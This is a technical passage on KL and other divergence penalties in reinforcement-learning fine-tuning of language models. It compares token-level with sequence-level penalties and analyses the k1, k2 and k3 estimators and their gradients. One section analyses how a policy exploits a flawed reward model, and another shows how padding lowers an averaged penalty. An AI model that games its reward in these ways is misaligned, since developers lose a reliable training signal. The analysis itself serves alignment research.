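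GRPO changes the optimum but preserves the equivalence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, normalising within a group makes training maximise 2 · arcsin √p instead of the success probability p. With a summed reverse KL penalty, the optimum is still a tilted reference, but β · √(p(1 − p)) replaces β. This coefficient is half of β at a success rate of 0.5 and about a tenth of β at 0.99.

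For other divergences, the relation behind f-DPO implies that, at the whole-response optimum, two responses to the same prompt with the same reward have the same sequence ratio. Under a token-level penalty, the relation applies at each prefix and the sequence ratio is the product of the resulting token ratios, so responses with equal rewards generally no longer have equal sequence ratios. The table gives the best policies under chi-squared in the example, again with β = 0.25.

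| Response | Reward | Best policy, sequence-level chi-squared | Best policy, token-level chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| ab | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| bb | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Each policy scores higher on its own objective. On the sequence-level objective, the sequence-level optimum scores 0.438 and the token-level policy scores 0.352. On the token-level objective, they score 0.479 and 0.516, respectively.

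### The accumulated ratio

The two chi-squared policies differ because their penalties treat the prefix differently. Let R = π(s)/π_ref(s) be the policy's probability ratio on a prefix s. If a continuation of s has ratio w, the complete response has ratio R · w.

Under sequence-level reverse KL, the log ratio of the response is log R + log w. The term log R is the same for every continuation, so it drops out of the choice of the next token. Under sequence-level chi-squared, R multiplies the ratio before the squaring. Per unit of the policy's probability of reaching s, the continuations from s contribute

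R · (1 + χ²(continuation)) − 1/R

to the penalty. Only R · χ²(continuation) depends on what the policy does next, so the effective coefficient at this prefix is βR. The same factor R appeared earlier as the extra weight on prefixes in the exact chi-squared formula.

Other divergences have their own version of this coefficient. The last two columns use the original policy from the two-token example, whose first token is *a* with probability 0.8, so R is 1.6 after *a* and 0.4 after *b*.

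| Sequence-level divergence | Effective coefficient | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β | β | β |
| Chi-squared | βR | 1.6β | 0.4β |
| Forward KL | β/R | 0.63β | 2.5β |
| Squared Hellinger | β/√R | 0.79β | 1.58β |

A sequence-level chi-squared penalty restrains the policy more on paths it has made more likely than they were under the reference model, and less on paths it has made less likely. Forward KL and squared Hellinger do the opposite. A token-level penalty on the policy's own prefixes applies the same coefficient β at every prefix, whichever divergence it uses, because it does not depend on R, the ratio of the prefix's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

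This explains the gap between the two optima in the previous table. The sequence-level policy picks *a* as the first token with probability 0.75, so R is 1.5 and the effective coefficient for the second token is 0.375. With that coefficient, the best probability of picking *a* again is 0.833. The token-level coefficient is still 0.25, and at that value the policy always picks *a* again.

The difference becomes very large over long responses. If the policy repeatedly gives a token probability 0.8 where the reference gives 0.5, R is typically around 15,000 after 50 such tokens. Sequence-level chi-squared then penalizes any further departure so heavily that the best continuation is close to the reference's. Token-level chi-squared adds a penalty of 0.36 for the fifty-first shift, the same as for the first.

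### Large changes at a few tokens, small changes at many

In a second example, every token is an independent choice between two options, and the reference gives each option probability 0.5. Policy A makes five tokens deterministic and leaves the others unchanged. Policy B raises the probability of one option from 0.50 to 0.55 at 500 tokens.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, summed over tokens | 5 | 5 |
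| Chi-squared, whole responses | 31 | 144 |
| Reverse KL, either way | 3.47 | 2.50 |
| Total variation, summed over tokens | 2.5 | 25 |
| Total variation, whole responses | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Squared Hellinger, summed over tokens | 2.93 | 1.25 |
| Squared Hellinger, whole responses | 1.65 | 0.93 |

Changing a penalty from token level to sequence level can change which policy it ranks as further from the reference. Summed token-level chi-squared ranks the two policies equal, while sequence-level chi-squared puts B almost five times as far away as A. If A made a sixth token deterministic, its sum would be 6 against B's 5, but its sequence-level value would be only 63, still below B's. Total variation already gives opposite rankings in the table. Summed over tokens, B is ten times as far from the reference as A, but over whole responses A is further.

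A few responses with very large likelihood ratios can greatly increase the chi-squared divergence. It equals the average ratio of a response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference, taken over the model's responses, minus 1. Every response from A has a ratio of 32, so A's chi-squared is 31. A typical response from B has a ratio of only about 12, but a small share of B's responses contain far more of the favoured options than usual and have ratios in the thousands. These raise B's average ratio to 145 and its chi-squared to 144.

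Only experiments can show which pattern real training produces. *Sparse but Critical*, a 2026 analysis of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, describes shifts closer to policy A's. Its appendix defines a hybrid in which a switching rule assigns selected tokens to one model and the rest to a second. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the hybrid and the first model comes only from the tokens assigned to the second. If training has changed a few tokens a lot and the others hardly at all, assigning those few to the first model removes most of the divergence.

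### Response length

A penalty summed over tokens depends on the total change in a response, while an averaged penalty depends only on the change per token. Policy B has a rate of 0.005 nats per token. If it kept that rate for 5,000 tokens instead of 500, its total would rise from 2.5 to 25 nats, but the averaged penalty would stay the same. At 25 nats, a typical response would be over 70 billion times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and the sequence-level total variation would exceed 0.999.

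Averaging also means that padding a response lowers the penalty. A's five deterministic tokens contribute 0.693 nats each, so the average over a five-token response is 0.693. If 495 tokens from the reference follow, the average drops to 0.007, although the first five tokens and the sequence-level divergence are unchanged. Optimisation that accounts for how the penalty depends on length therefore favours longer responses.

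How much this dilution matters depends on what else the method divides by length. In the GRPO objective that Yao, Wang and colleagues write out, the factor 1/T multiplies both the reward term and the penalty. The balance between them within a single response is therefore the same as in a sum, but each token of a long response counts less in the update. The dilution applies in full when an objective combines an undivided reward with an averaged penalty, as the one from Agarwal and colleagues does.

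An averaged penalty also doesn't fit the recursion for V, because the weight on each token's divergence depends on the response's final length, which the prefix doesn't determine. Dividing by a fixed number avoids this problem. *Sparse but Critical* treats every response as having the maximum length by letting the end-of-sequence token repeat. The repeated tokens add no divergence, so averaging over that fixed length is equivalent to using the sum with a smaller β.

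### Prefixes from a fixed dataset

The penalty can also be averaged over prefixes from a source other than the policy. The penalty at prefix s then has weight q(s), the probability of s in that source, while the reward that follows s has weight π(s), the policy's probability of reaching it. The effective penalty coefficient at s is therefore β · q(s)/π(s). With prefixes from the reference, this is β/R, where R = π(s)/π_ref(s), so the coefficient falls below β at prefixes the policy reaches more often than the reference does. This weighting matches the sequence-level penalty exactly for forward KL, but for a token-level reverse KL or chi-squared penalty it is a side effect of the data source.

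At a prefix that the dataset doesn't contain, the coefficient is zero. If the dataset in the two-token example held only responses that begin with b, the policy could always follow a with a second a without penalty. In longer responses, the policy soon reaches prefixes that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 responses from the reference to one prompt, and the policy makes 20 binary tokens deterministic. The chance that a reference response begins with those 20 tokens is about one in a million, so the dataset probably contains no such response, in which case the penalty doesn't constrain what the policy writes after them.

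Zhang proves that the regularised optimum is the only zero-loss solution to a regression on fixed data if the model can represent that optimum and the data cover every possible context and outcome. A finite dataset of long responses cannot meet the second condition. A neural network uses the same parameters to produce the next-token distributions at all prefixes, so limiting how much the model changes at prefixes in the data also tends to limit how much it changes at similar prefixes, though the penalty doesn't guarantee this.

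How much reward the policy loses depends on the prefixes it reaches itself. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) use an identity for KL-regularised problems in which the shortfall from the best possible return equals a multiple of KL(π‖π⋆), accumulated over the states that π visits. They trained a 2-billion-parameter web agent and then reversed the order of the fields in its observations. The optimal decisions didn't change, but the agent's shortfall rose from 0.015 to 0.484 and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. The experiment changed the format of the input, not the source of the prefixes, but it shows that a policy can agree closely with the optimal one in familiar contexts and still make large errors in others.

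### Exploiting a flawed reward

Policies A and B correspond to two ways of exploiting a reward. A reward model might score a particular opening phrase too highly, and the policy can produce that phrase by changing a few tokens. Or it might give higher scores to a general style, which the policy can adopt by slightly shifting the probabilities of many tokens.

Suppose one flawed reward is 1 when all five of A's tokens take the favoured value and 0 otherwise. The reference averages 0.03 and A averages 1. A second flawed reward is 1 when at least 263 of B's 500 tokens take the favoured value and 0 otherwise. The reference averages 0.13 and B averages 0.87. Dividing each gain over the reference by the corresponding penalty, before scaling by β, gives the largest β at which the complete exploit still scores at least as well as the reference.

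| Penalty | Five decisive tokens | Slight shift in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Chi-squared, summed over tokens | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Chi-squared, whole responses | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Total variation, summed over tokens | 0.39 | 0.030 |
| Total variation, whole responses | 1 | 1 |

These settings are not safe, because a partial exploit can still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty at a β that deters a complete one. But the two columns show where each penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, the summed total variation penalty exceeds the reward gained from the slight shift but is far smaller than the reward gained from the five-token exploit. Reverse KL treats the two almost equally.

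Decisive tokens are often rare under the reference, which widens the gap between penalties. If a policy makes a token certain when the reference gave it a probability of 0.001, the total variation at that token is 0.999, the reverse KL is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared is 999. Three such tokens add up to less than an eighth of policy B's summed total variation. Their summed chi-squared is about 3,000, while their sequence-level chi-squared is about a billion.

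A bounded divergence over whole responses has a different weakness, because the penalty can never exceed β times the divergence's maximum. In the two-token example with a reward for aa alone, the best policy under sequence-level total variation writes aa every time if β is below 1 and stays at the reference if β is above 1. If the rewarded response were one specific sequence of 100 binary tokens, the threshold would still be about 1. Summed token-level total variation is much stricter for long scripted responses like this one, since the policy would commit to the sequence from the first token only if β were below about 0.02.

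*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that protection against reward hacking should depend on which states a policy reaches as well as how it acts in each one. It recommends a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits. For text, a state is a whole prefix, so this penalty does depend on the accumulated ratio. The paper defines a usable proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and proves that the proxy minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

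A standard inequality shows why chi-squared fits this purpose. For any function g of the response, such as the error in a reward model,

E_π[g] − E_ref[g] ≤ (standard deviation of g under π_ref) · √χ²(π‖π_ref)

The errors that matter are then the ones that appear in the reference's own responses, and sequence-level chi-squared, unlike the token-level sum, limits how far training can amplify them. The reward that policy A exploits has a standard deviation of 0.174 under the reference. Multiplying this by the square root of the sequence-level chi-squared, √31, gives 0.97, which equals A's gain. Using the token-level sum of 5 instead of 31 would give 0.39, less than half the gain.

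### The case for token-level control

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives the main argument for doing without sequence-level control. Sequence-level KL also penalizes a token for later divergence, so the first token's penalty in a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens includes almost 10,000 later log ratios, most of which may have little to do with that token. Zhang and Ba prefer to penalize each token only for the divergence at its own prefix, especially when a program checks the answers and the reward is reliable.

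For reverse KL, whether a token's update accounts for the penalties on later tokens affects the gradient but not the value of the penalty. If a method omits those later penalties, training is no longer guaranteed to move toward the tilted reference, which is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponentiated reward. This may matter little when the reward is reliable, because the exact shape of the optimum is then less important.

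Zhang and Ba's evidence for the choice is suggestive, but it compares whole methods and so doesn't isolate the level of the penalty. On question answering with a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.2% across seven datasets with GRPO and 10.6% with WARP, which uses sequence-level KL. WARP also replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's weights, but this is unlikely to explain its low score, because GRPO's score rose to 34.8% when Zhang and Ba gave it a moving-average reference too.

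The case for token-level control is stronger for divergences other than KL. A token-level penalty has the same coefficient, β, at every prefix, whereas under sequence-level chi-squared the coefficient can vary by many orders of magnitude between responses in the same batch. Token-level chi-squared also can't exceed 1/p − 1 at any step, where p is the reference's smallest next-token probability. With a uniform reference over 500 binary tokens, the maximum is 1 per token but about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for a whole response. Token-level control also lets the policy keep adapting late in a response, even if it departed from the reference early on.

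A token-level penalty can also have a different coefficient at each position. Zhao, Wang and Wu (*Se-DPO*, 2026) modify DPO so that tokens with a larger implicit reward, β times the absolute log ratio, have a weaker KL penalty and can move further from the reference. They tighten the penalty where the reference is uncertain, since log ratios are noisier there. They acknowledge that with varying coefficients the normalising constants no longer cancel between the preferred and rejected responses, so their loss only approximates the objective it comes from. In one of their settings, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO, but scored 6.9 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.2 for DPO. The method would also loosen the penalty on tokens through which the policy exploits a flaw in the preference data, since they too would have a large implicit reward.

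## Estimating the size of the penalty from samples

The divergences in the examples so far were exact sums over every response. For a large model, training software has to estimate them from sampled responses. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. Its variance measures how widely estimates scatter around that average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n but leaves any bias unchanged. The results below apply to the size of the penalty, not its gradient.

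### Three estimators for one token

Suppose the policy samples a token, and let ρ = π_ref/π be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token. The usual estimators of the token-level reverse KL are

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = −log ρ + ρ − 1

They spread through an informal note by the researcher John Schulman, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). For the first token of the two-token example, where the policy gives a and b probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference gives 0.5 to each, the estimators take these values:

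| Estimator | If the token is a | If the token is b | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.038 |

The true reverse KL is 0.193. The k1 estimator is unbiased because reverse KL is defined as the average log ratio under the policy. However, the standard deviation of k1 is 0.55, almost three times the true value, and one in five estimates is negative, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

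k3 is unbiased because ρ averages 1 under the policy:

E_π[ρ] = Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1

The added term ρ − 1 therefore averages zero, provided the token comes from the current policy, a condition that Yao and colleagues state explicitly in their analysis of GRPO. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe the term as a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that offsets some of the random error in an estimate. It is negative when the log ratio is high, which lowers the estimate, and positive when the log ratio is low, which raises it. Since log ρ never exceeds ρ − 1, k3 is never negative.

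k2 is biased, but only slightly when the models are close. Write ℓ for the log ratio −log ρ, so that ρ = exp(−ℓ). Expanding the exponential in E[ρ] = 1 gives

E[ℓ] = E[ℓ²]/2 − E[ℓ³]/6 + …

The left side is the KL divergence, and the first term on the right is the average of k2. The lowest-order term in the bias is therefore cubic in the log ratio, so the bias shrinks quickly as the models become more similar.

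With few samples, a small bias can matter less than a large variance. In the example, k2 has a lower mean squared error than k3 for averages of up to 54 samples, and a lower one than k1 for up to about 700. Tang and Munos found the same pattern in simulations on small tables of probabilities. There, k2 had a lower error than k1 at small sample sizes, but its error stopped falling as the sample grew. The error of k3 was generally lower than that of k1.

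### When k3 is less accurate than k1

Shah and colleagues say that practitioners often prefer k3 because of its lower variance, but lower variance is not guaranteed. Multiplying the correction by any coefficient λ leaves the estimator unbiased. Amini and colleagues show that the covariance between the log ratio and the correction is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. The variance of ρ under the policy is χ²(π_ref‖π), so

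Var[k1 + λ(ρ − 1)] = Var[k1] + λ² · χ²(π_ref‖π) − 2λ · [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

k3 is the case λ = 1. For the first token this gives 0.307 + 0.563 − 0.832 = 0.038, as in the table. k3 has a lower variance than k1 only when χ²(π_ref‖π) is less than twice the sum of the two KL divergences. If the reference gives two tokens 0.5 each, that condition fails once the policy gives one of them more than about 0.90.

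The chi-squared term divides by the policy's probability, so it is large when the policy has nearly stopped producing a token that is still likely under the reference. Suppose the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy has moved from there to 0.999 and 0.001. The true KL is 0.685, and the variance is 0.05 for k1 and 242 for k3. The value of k3 is 0.193 for the common token and 493 for the rare one. About 90% of batches of 100 tokens contain no rare token, so their k3 average is 0.193, less than a third of the true KL. The remaining batches average at least 5. Because most batches give the same low estimate, agreement between batches does not show that k3 is accurate.

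The variance is smallest when λ equals the sum of the two KL divergences divided by χ²(π_ref‖π), which is 0.74 for the first token. With only two possible tokens, this λ removes all the variance. With a full vocabulary, it usually removes only part, and software has to estimate λ from samples.

### The correction for other divergences

The same idea applies to any f-divergence. When tokens come from the policy,

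D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ρ · f(1/ρ)]

because the factor ρ converts an average under the policy into one under the reference. Zhang and Ba list this one-sample estimator for the common divergences. To make it non-negative, subtract from f its tangent at ratio 1, replacing f(u) by

f(u) − f′(1) · (u − 1)

An f-divergence is the average of f(u) under the reference, where u = π/π_ref and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Subtracting the tangent to f at u = 1 doesn't change this average, because u averages 1 under the reference. It also makes every sample's estimate zero or more, because a convex function never falls below its tangent.

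For reverse KL, f(u) = u log u has slope 1 at u = 1. Subtracting the tangent gives u log u − u + 1, and the one-sample estimator becomes k3. For forward KL, f(u) = −log u has slope −1, and the same subtraction turns the estimator into ρ log ρ − ρ + 1. On the first token, this reduces the variance of the forward KL estimate from 1.07 to 0.08. Amini and colleagues derive k3 in a related way. They start from negative entropy, which is a convex function of the whole distribution, and take the gap between it and its tangent plane.

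The functions given earlier for chi-squared, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon already have zero slope at u = 1, so the correction does not change them. The function for total variation has a corner there, but it is already non-negative. As with k3, non-negative estimates can still have a very large variance.

### From tokens to whole responses

Because log ratios add up over tokens, k1 gives the same number whether it is computed per token and summed or computed once for the whole response. For k3, the two methods can give different numbers, because the per-token sum includes a separate correction for each token's ratio, while the whole-response version has one correction based on the product of all the token ratios. Both versions of k3 are unbiased estimators of the sequence-level reverse KL, which is 0.347 in the two-token example.

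| Response | Probability under π | k1 | Summed token k3 | Whole-response k3 | Summed exact token KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.64 | 0.940 | 0.190 | 0.331 | 0.385 |
| ab | 0.16 | −0.446 | 0.679 | 0.116 | 0.385 |
| ba | 0.10 | −0.916 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| bb | 0.10 | −0.916 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| Variance | | 0.645 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

Whole-response k3 is more accurate than summed token k3 for two-token responses, but less accurate for longer ones. If the tokens are independent and each has χ²(π_ref‖π) = c, the sequence-level ρ has variance (1 + c)^T − 1 after T tokens, while the variance of a sum over tokens grows only in proportion to T.

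The next table shows the effect on 500 independent binary tokens. The reference gives each option probability 0.5, and the policy raises the probability of one option at every position.

| Policy's probability | True sequence KL | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of summed token k3 | Standard deviation of whole-response k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 0.15 |
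| 0.55 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 27,000 |
| 0.80 | 96.4 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 × 10⁴⁸ |

Summed token k3 does unusually well here because each token has only two options, which are nearly symmetric. A full vocabulary also contains rare tokens whose probability the policy has reduced to almost zero, as in the earlier case with a variance of 242.

In the row for 0.60, almost every response has a ρ close to zero, so whole-response k3 is roughly the log ratio minus 1. A batch of 1,000 responses will usually average about 9.1 instead of 10.1. The missing 1 nat comes from responses typical of the reference. Half of the mean of ρ comes from responses in which the favoured option appears at most 250 times. The policy generates about four of these per million responses, and each has a k3 of at least 27,000.

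k2 fails on whole responses for a different reason. In the same row, its average is about 60 on the whole response, because squaring a log ratio near 10 gives a number near 100. Summing k2 over tokens gives 9.97, a bias of 1%.

Sequence-level chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples. χ²(π‖π_ref) is the average sequence ratio under the policy, minus 1. In the row for 0.60, that average is 3.3 × 10⁸, but a typical response has a ratio of only about 24,000. Most of the average comes from rare responses with far larger ratios, so a batch of 1,000 responses usually gives an estimate several times too low. Forward KL is also hard to estimate from policy samples, because its estimator multiplies by ρ. With samples from the reference, it is a plain average of log(π_ref/π) and is as easy to estimate as k1.

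For some bounded divergences, rewriting the estimator avoids the exponential variance. The usual estimator of total variation, ½ abs(1 − ρ), has a standard deviation of about 13,500 in the row for 0.60. Adding ½(1 − ρ), which averages zero, gives max(1 − ρ, 0), which always lies between 0 and 1 and averages to the true value of 0.98. For squared Hellinger, subtracting ρ − 1 from the estimator (1 − √ρ)² leaves 2 − 2√ρ, whose variance is at most 4 at any length. Both zero-mean corrections remove the extreme ratios, whereas the one in k3 introduces them. The divergences still saturate on long responses, so a precise estimate may show only that the value is close to its maximum.

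### Averaging exactly over the next token

k1 uses one sampled token at each prefix, although both models output probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use those probabilities. Their estimator samples a response from the policy, computes the exact next-token KL at each of its prefixes, and adds up the results, which gives the same sum that *Soft Preference Optimization* uses as a penalty. They call this a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, after a theorem on reducing variance by replacing a random quantity with its average given some of the data. Here the quantity is a token's log ratio and the data are the prefix. The average log ratio given the prefix is the token-level KL, so the chain rule makes the sum unbiased for the sequence-level KL. Every term is non-negative. Only the choice of prefixes is still random, so the estimator has no variance at all when the tokens are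 independent, as in the 500-token example.

Averaging given the prefix never increases the variance at a single position. It can increase the variance of the whole sum, although Amini and colleagues claim that it cannot. Suppose the policy begins a response with 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5, and always continues with the token a. Under the reference, the first token is 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, and the next token is a with probability 1 after 0 and 0.25 after 1. Both of the policy's responses have a sequence ratio of 2.5, so k1 is always 0.916 and has zero variance. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.223 for the response that begins with 0 and 1.609 for the other, so its variance is 0.48.

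In this example, the opening token with the lower log ratio leads to the prefix with the higher divergence, so the two effects cancel and reduce the variance of k1. The paper's proof ignores such correlations because it uses a separately sampled response for each position and then treats them as a single response. The estimator is still unbiased, and its variance is likely to be lower than that of k1 whenever most of the noise in k1 comes from the choice of token at each prefix.

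Their experiment was such a case. The reference was a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews. The policy was the same model after further training with DPO to write positive reviews. They took 512 openings of two to eight tokens, used the policy to sample 4,000 continuations of each, and compared the estimators on these samples. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation, aggregated over the openings.

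| Estimator | 1 sample per opening | 10 samples per opening |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Whole-response k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k1 with an estimated best λ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of samples would. Tuning λ made no visible difference. Amini and colleagues also tried the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which counts each distinct response once and divides its contribution to the KL by its probability of entering the sample, but it did no better than k1.

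The experiments applied k3 only to whole responses, so they provide little evidence about the version in GRPO, which sums k3 over tokens. k3 was most unstable on neutral openings and on openings chosen to provoke a negative review. In those cases the policy occasionally still wrote a negative review. The reference model gave such reviews a far higher probability than the policy did, so ρ, the ratio of the reference probability to the policy probability, became enormous.

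The mean of 6.28 is surprisingly low for an unbiased estimator. Amini and colleagues attribute it to numerical instability when computing ρ. A mean 0.48 too low implies that the sampled values of ρ averaged 0.52 instead of 1. Part of the explanation may be that the samples contained too few of the rare responses with a large ρ, which would produce the same shortfall even with exact arithmetic.

The exact sum adds little computing time, because comparing the next-token probabilities takes less work than producing them. The memory needed to hold the full distributions is a more serious problem.

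### Top-k approximations

Truncating the vocabulary saves this memory but can introduce a bias. Take the four-token vocabulary from the earlier comparison of truncation methods, where the policy's probabilities were 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the reference's were 0.25, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30. With the policy's top two tokens:

| Method | Mean | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 on the sampled token | 0.361 | 0 | 0.487 |
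| Terms for the top two tokens only | 0.555 | 0.194 | 0 |
| Top two tokens and a tail bucket | 0.335 | −0.026 | 0 |
| Top two tokens, plus k1 if the response's token is in the tail | 0.361 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Top two tokens, plus a separately drawn tail token | 0.361 | 0 | 0.009 |

Dropping the tail here overestimates the KL, because the omitted tokens have become less likely and their log ratios are negative. With other distributions, dropping the tail can underestimate it. The error can be large even when the tail probability is small, because the log ratios in the tail can be large.

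Zhang and Ba remove the bias by sampling from the tail, meaning the tokens outside the top k. They compute the terms for the top k tokens exactly, draw one extra token from the tail, and multiply its log ratio by the policy's total probability for the tail. They prove that the result is unbiased whichever tokens' terms are computed exactly. The last two rows show why they draw an extra token instead of reusing the one in the response. The response's token falls in the tail only 20% of the time here, so the other 80% of the time it gives no information about the tail.

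The choice between a tail bucket and a sampled tail depends on the number of samples. At this prefix, the bucket's bias is small enough that it has the lower mean squared error for averages of up to 13 samples. Zhang and Ba found a similar trade-off for gradients in a synthetic test with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Dropping the tail gave a lower error until the number of sampled tokens passed a threshold, because more samples reduce sampling noise but not bias.

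### Samples from an older policy

All of the unbiasedness results above assume that the current policy wrote the responses. If they came from a behaviour policy μ, usually an older copy, k1 has a different average:

E_μ[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

The average equals the distance of the older copy, μ, from the reference minus its distance from the current policy. If μ still equals the reference, the average is negative however far the policy has moved.

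The two-token example shows what different corrections achieve when the samples come from the reference and the true value is 0.347.

| Estimate from old samples | Average |
|---|---|
| k1, no reweighting | −0.335 |
| Summed token k3, no reweighting | 0.509 |
| k1 or k3, each token reweighted by its own ratio π/μ | 0.289 |
| Exact token KL, no reweighting | 0.289 |
| Any of these token estimates, reweighted by the sequence ratio π/μ | 0.347 |

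In the last row, k1 and k3 use the full sequence ratio instead of the token ratios. As in the surrogate objective, token ratios leave the prefixes uncorrected, so using them gives a sum of exact token-level KL divergences averaged over old prefixes. The exact token KL gives this average without ratios, since it doesn't depend on which token μ sampled.

The sequence ratio also corrects the prefixes, and Amini and colleagues give versions of both k1 and their own estimator that use it. But the variance of the ratio, χ²(π‖μ), can again grow exponentially with length. By a common rule of thumb, n reweighted samples are worth about n/(1 + χ²) fresh ones. If the policy's probability for one of two possible tokens has moved from 0.50 to 0.51 at every position since the older copy generated the data, 1,000 responses are worth about 820 fresh ones when each is 500 tokens long, and about 18 when each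 is 10,000 tokens long.

A less noisy correction weights the exact KL at each prefix by the ratio for that prefix alone, π(s_t)/μ(s_t). The ratios of later tokens average 1, so leaving them out introduces no bias. In the two-token example, this reduces the variance of the reweighted exact-KL estimate from 0.141 to 0.024. The biased estimate without reweighting still has a lower mean squared error when averaged over up to four samples. On long responses, the prefix ratio still becomes very noisy towards the end.

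Shah and colleagues report that implementations commonly weight the KL by token ratios when it is in the reward, and use no ratio when it is in the loss, as in GRPO. Both practices introduce an error whose size depends on how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch.

Using separate software for generation and training creates the same problem even when the parameters are current, because μ is then the generation software's distribution. When the two differ only by small rounding errors, KL(μ‖π) is tiny and k1 is close to the generation software's KL from the reference. k3 is more sensitive to differences between the two distributions. Suppose that, after a routing change like the one described earlier, the generation software samples a token with probability 0.9, while the training software gives it 0.001 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference. Then ρ is 900 and k3 is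 892 for that token, while k1 is −6.8.

The estimate also depends on which software computes each log-probability. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so k1 is zero if the training software computes both log-probabilities. If the generation software computes the policy's log-probability instead, the average of k1 is already positive.

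## Differentiating the penalty

An optimiser uses the gradient of the penalty, written ∇ below, which is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient, because the policy affects the average E_π[k] through both the formula for k and how often each response is sampled. Training software automatically differentiates the formula but misses the effect on sampling, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed data.

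### The two parts of the gradient

Write the average as Σ π(y) · k(y), apply the product rule, and use the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k · ∇log π]

The gradient ∇E_π[k] is the sum of E_π[∇k] and E_π[k · ∇log π]. The first term is the effect of changing the value of k while the samples stay the same, and the second is the effect of changing how often the policy produces each sample. An estimate placed in the loss supplies only the first term, while one placed in the reward supplies only the second, because the software treats it as a constant weight. Tang and Munos build their analysis on this identity, as do Shah and colleagues.

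Probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero under the policy. Adding a constant to its weight therefore changes nothing on average. For reverse KL this leaves

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π]

Take the first token of the two-token example, where the policy picks a with probability p = 0.8 and the reference with probability 0.5. The derivative of the reverse KL with respect to p is log(p/(1 − p)) = log 4 = 1.386. The derivative of log π is 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the token is a and −1/0.2 = −5 if it is b. Weighting by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the average gradient for each estimator:

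| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | Both parts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| k2 | −0.309 | 1.386 | 1.077 |
| k3 | −0.489 | 1.875 | 1.386 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased for the value, so their two parts add up to the correct 1.386. Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss reach it with one part.

### Each estimator at one token

Differentiating k1 gives ∇log π, which does not depend on the reference model and averages to zero. A larger β therefore adds more noise to the gradient without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

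Differentiating k2 gives the log ratio times ∇log π, which is the expression for the reverse KL gradient. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, omitting part of its gradient cancels that bias.

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − ρ) · ∇log π, where ρ = π_ref/π. The first term, ∇log π, comes from the k1 inside k3 and averages to zero under the policy. The entire average gradient therefore comes from the second term, −ρ · ∇log π, which is the gradient of the correction ρ − 1 that was added only to reduce variance. The factor ρ converts the average under the policy into an average under the reference, so the result is the gradient of forward KL, which is 1.875 in the example. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying the correction by a coefficient λ leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by λ. If a developer set λ to 0.74, the value that minimised the variance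 at this token, the penalty's average gradient would shrink by about a quarter while the average KL in the logs stayed the same.

When the objective includes a reward, forward and reverse KL penalties lead to different optimal policies. For a single action, Tang and Munos give the optimum under forward KL as β · π_ref/(λ⋆ − r), where the constant λ⋆ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference gives actions a and b equal probability, a earns a reward of 1, b earns 0, and β is 0.25. The probability of a is then 0.890 under forward KL and 0.982 under reverse KL, where the optimum is the tilted reference.

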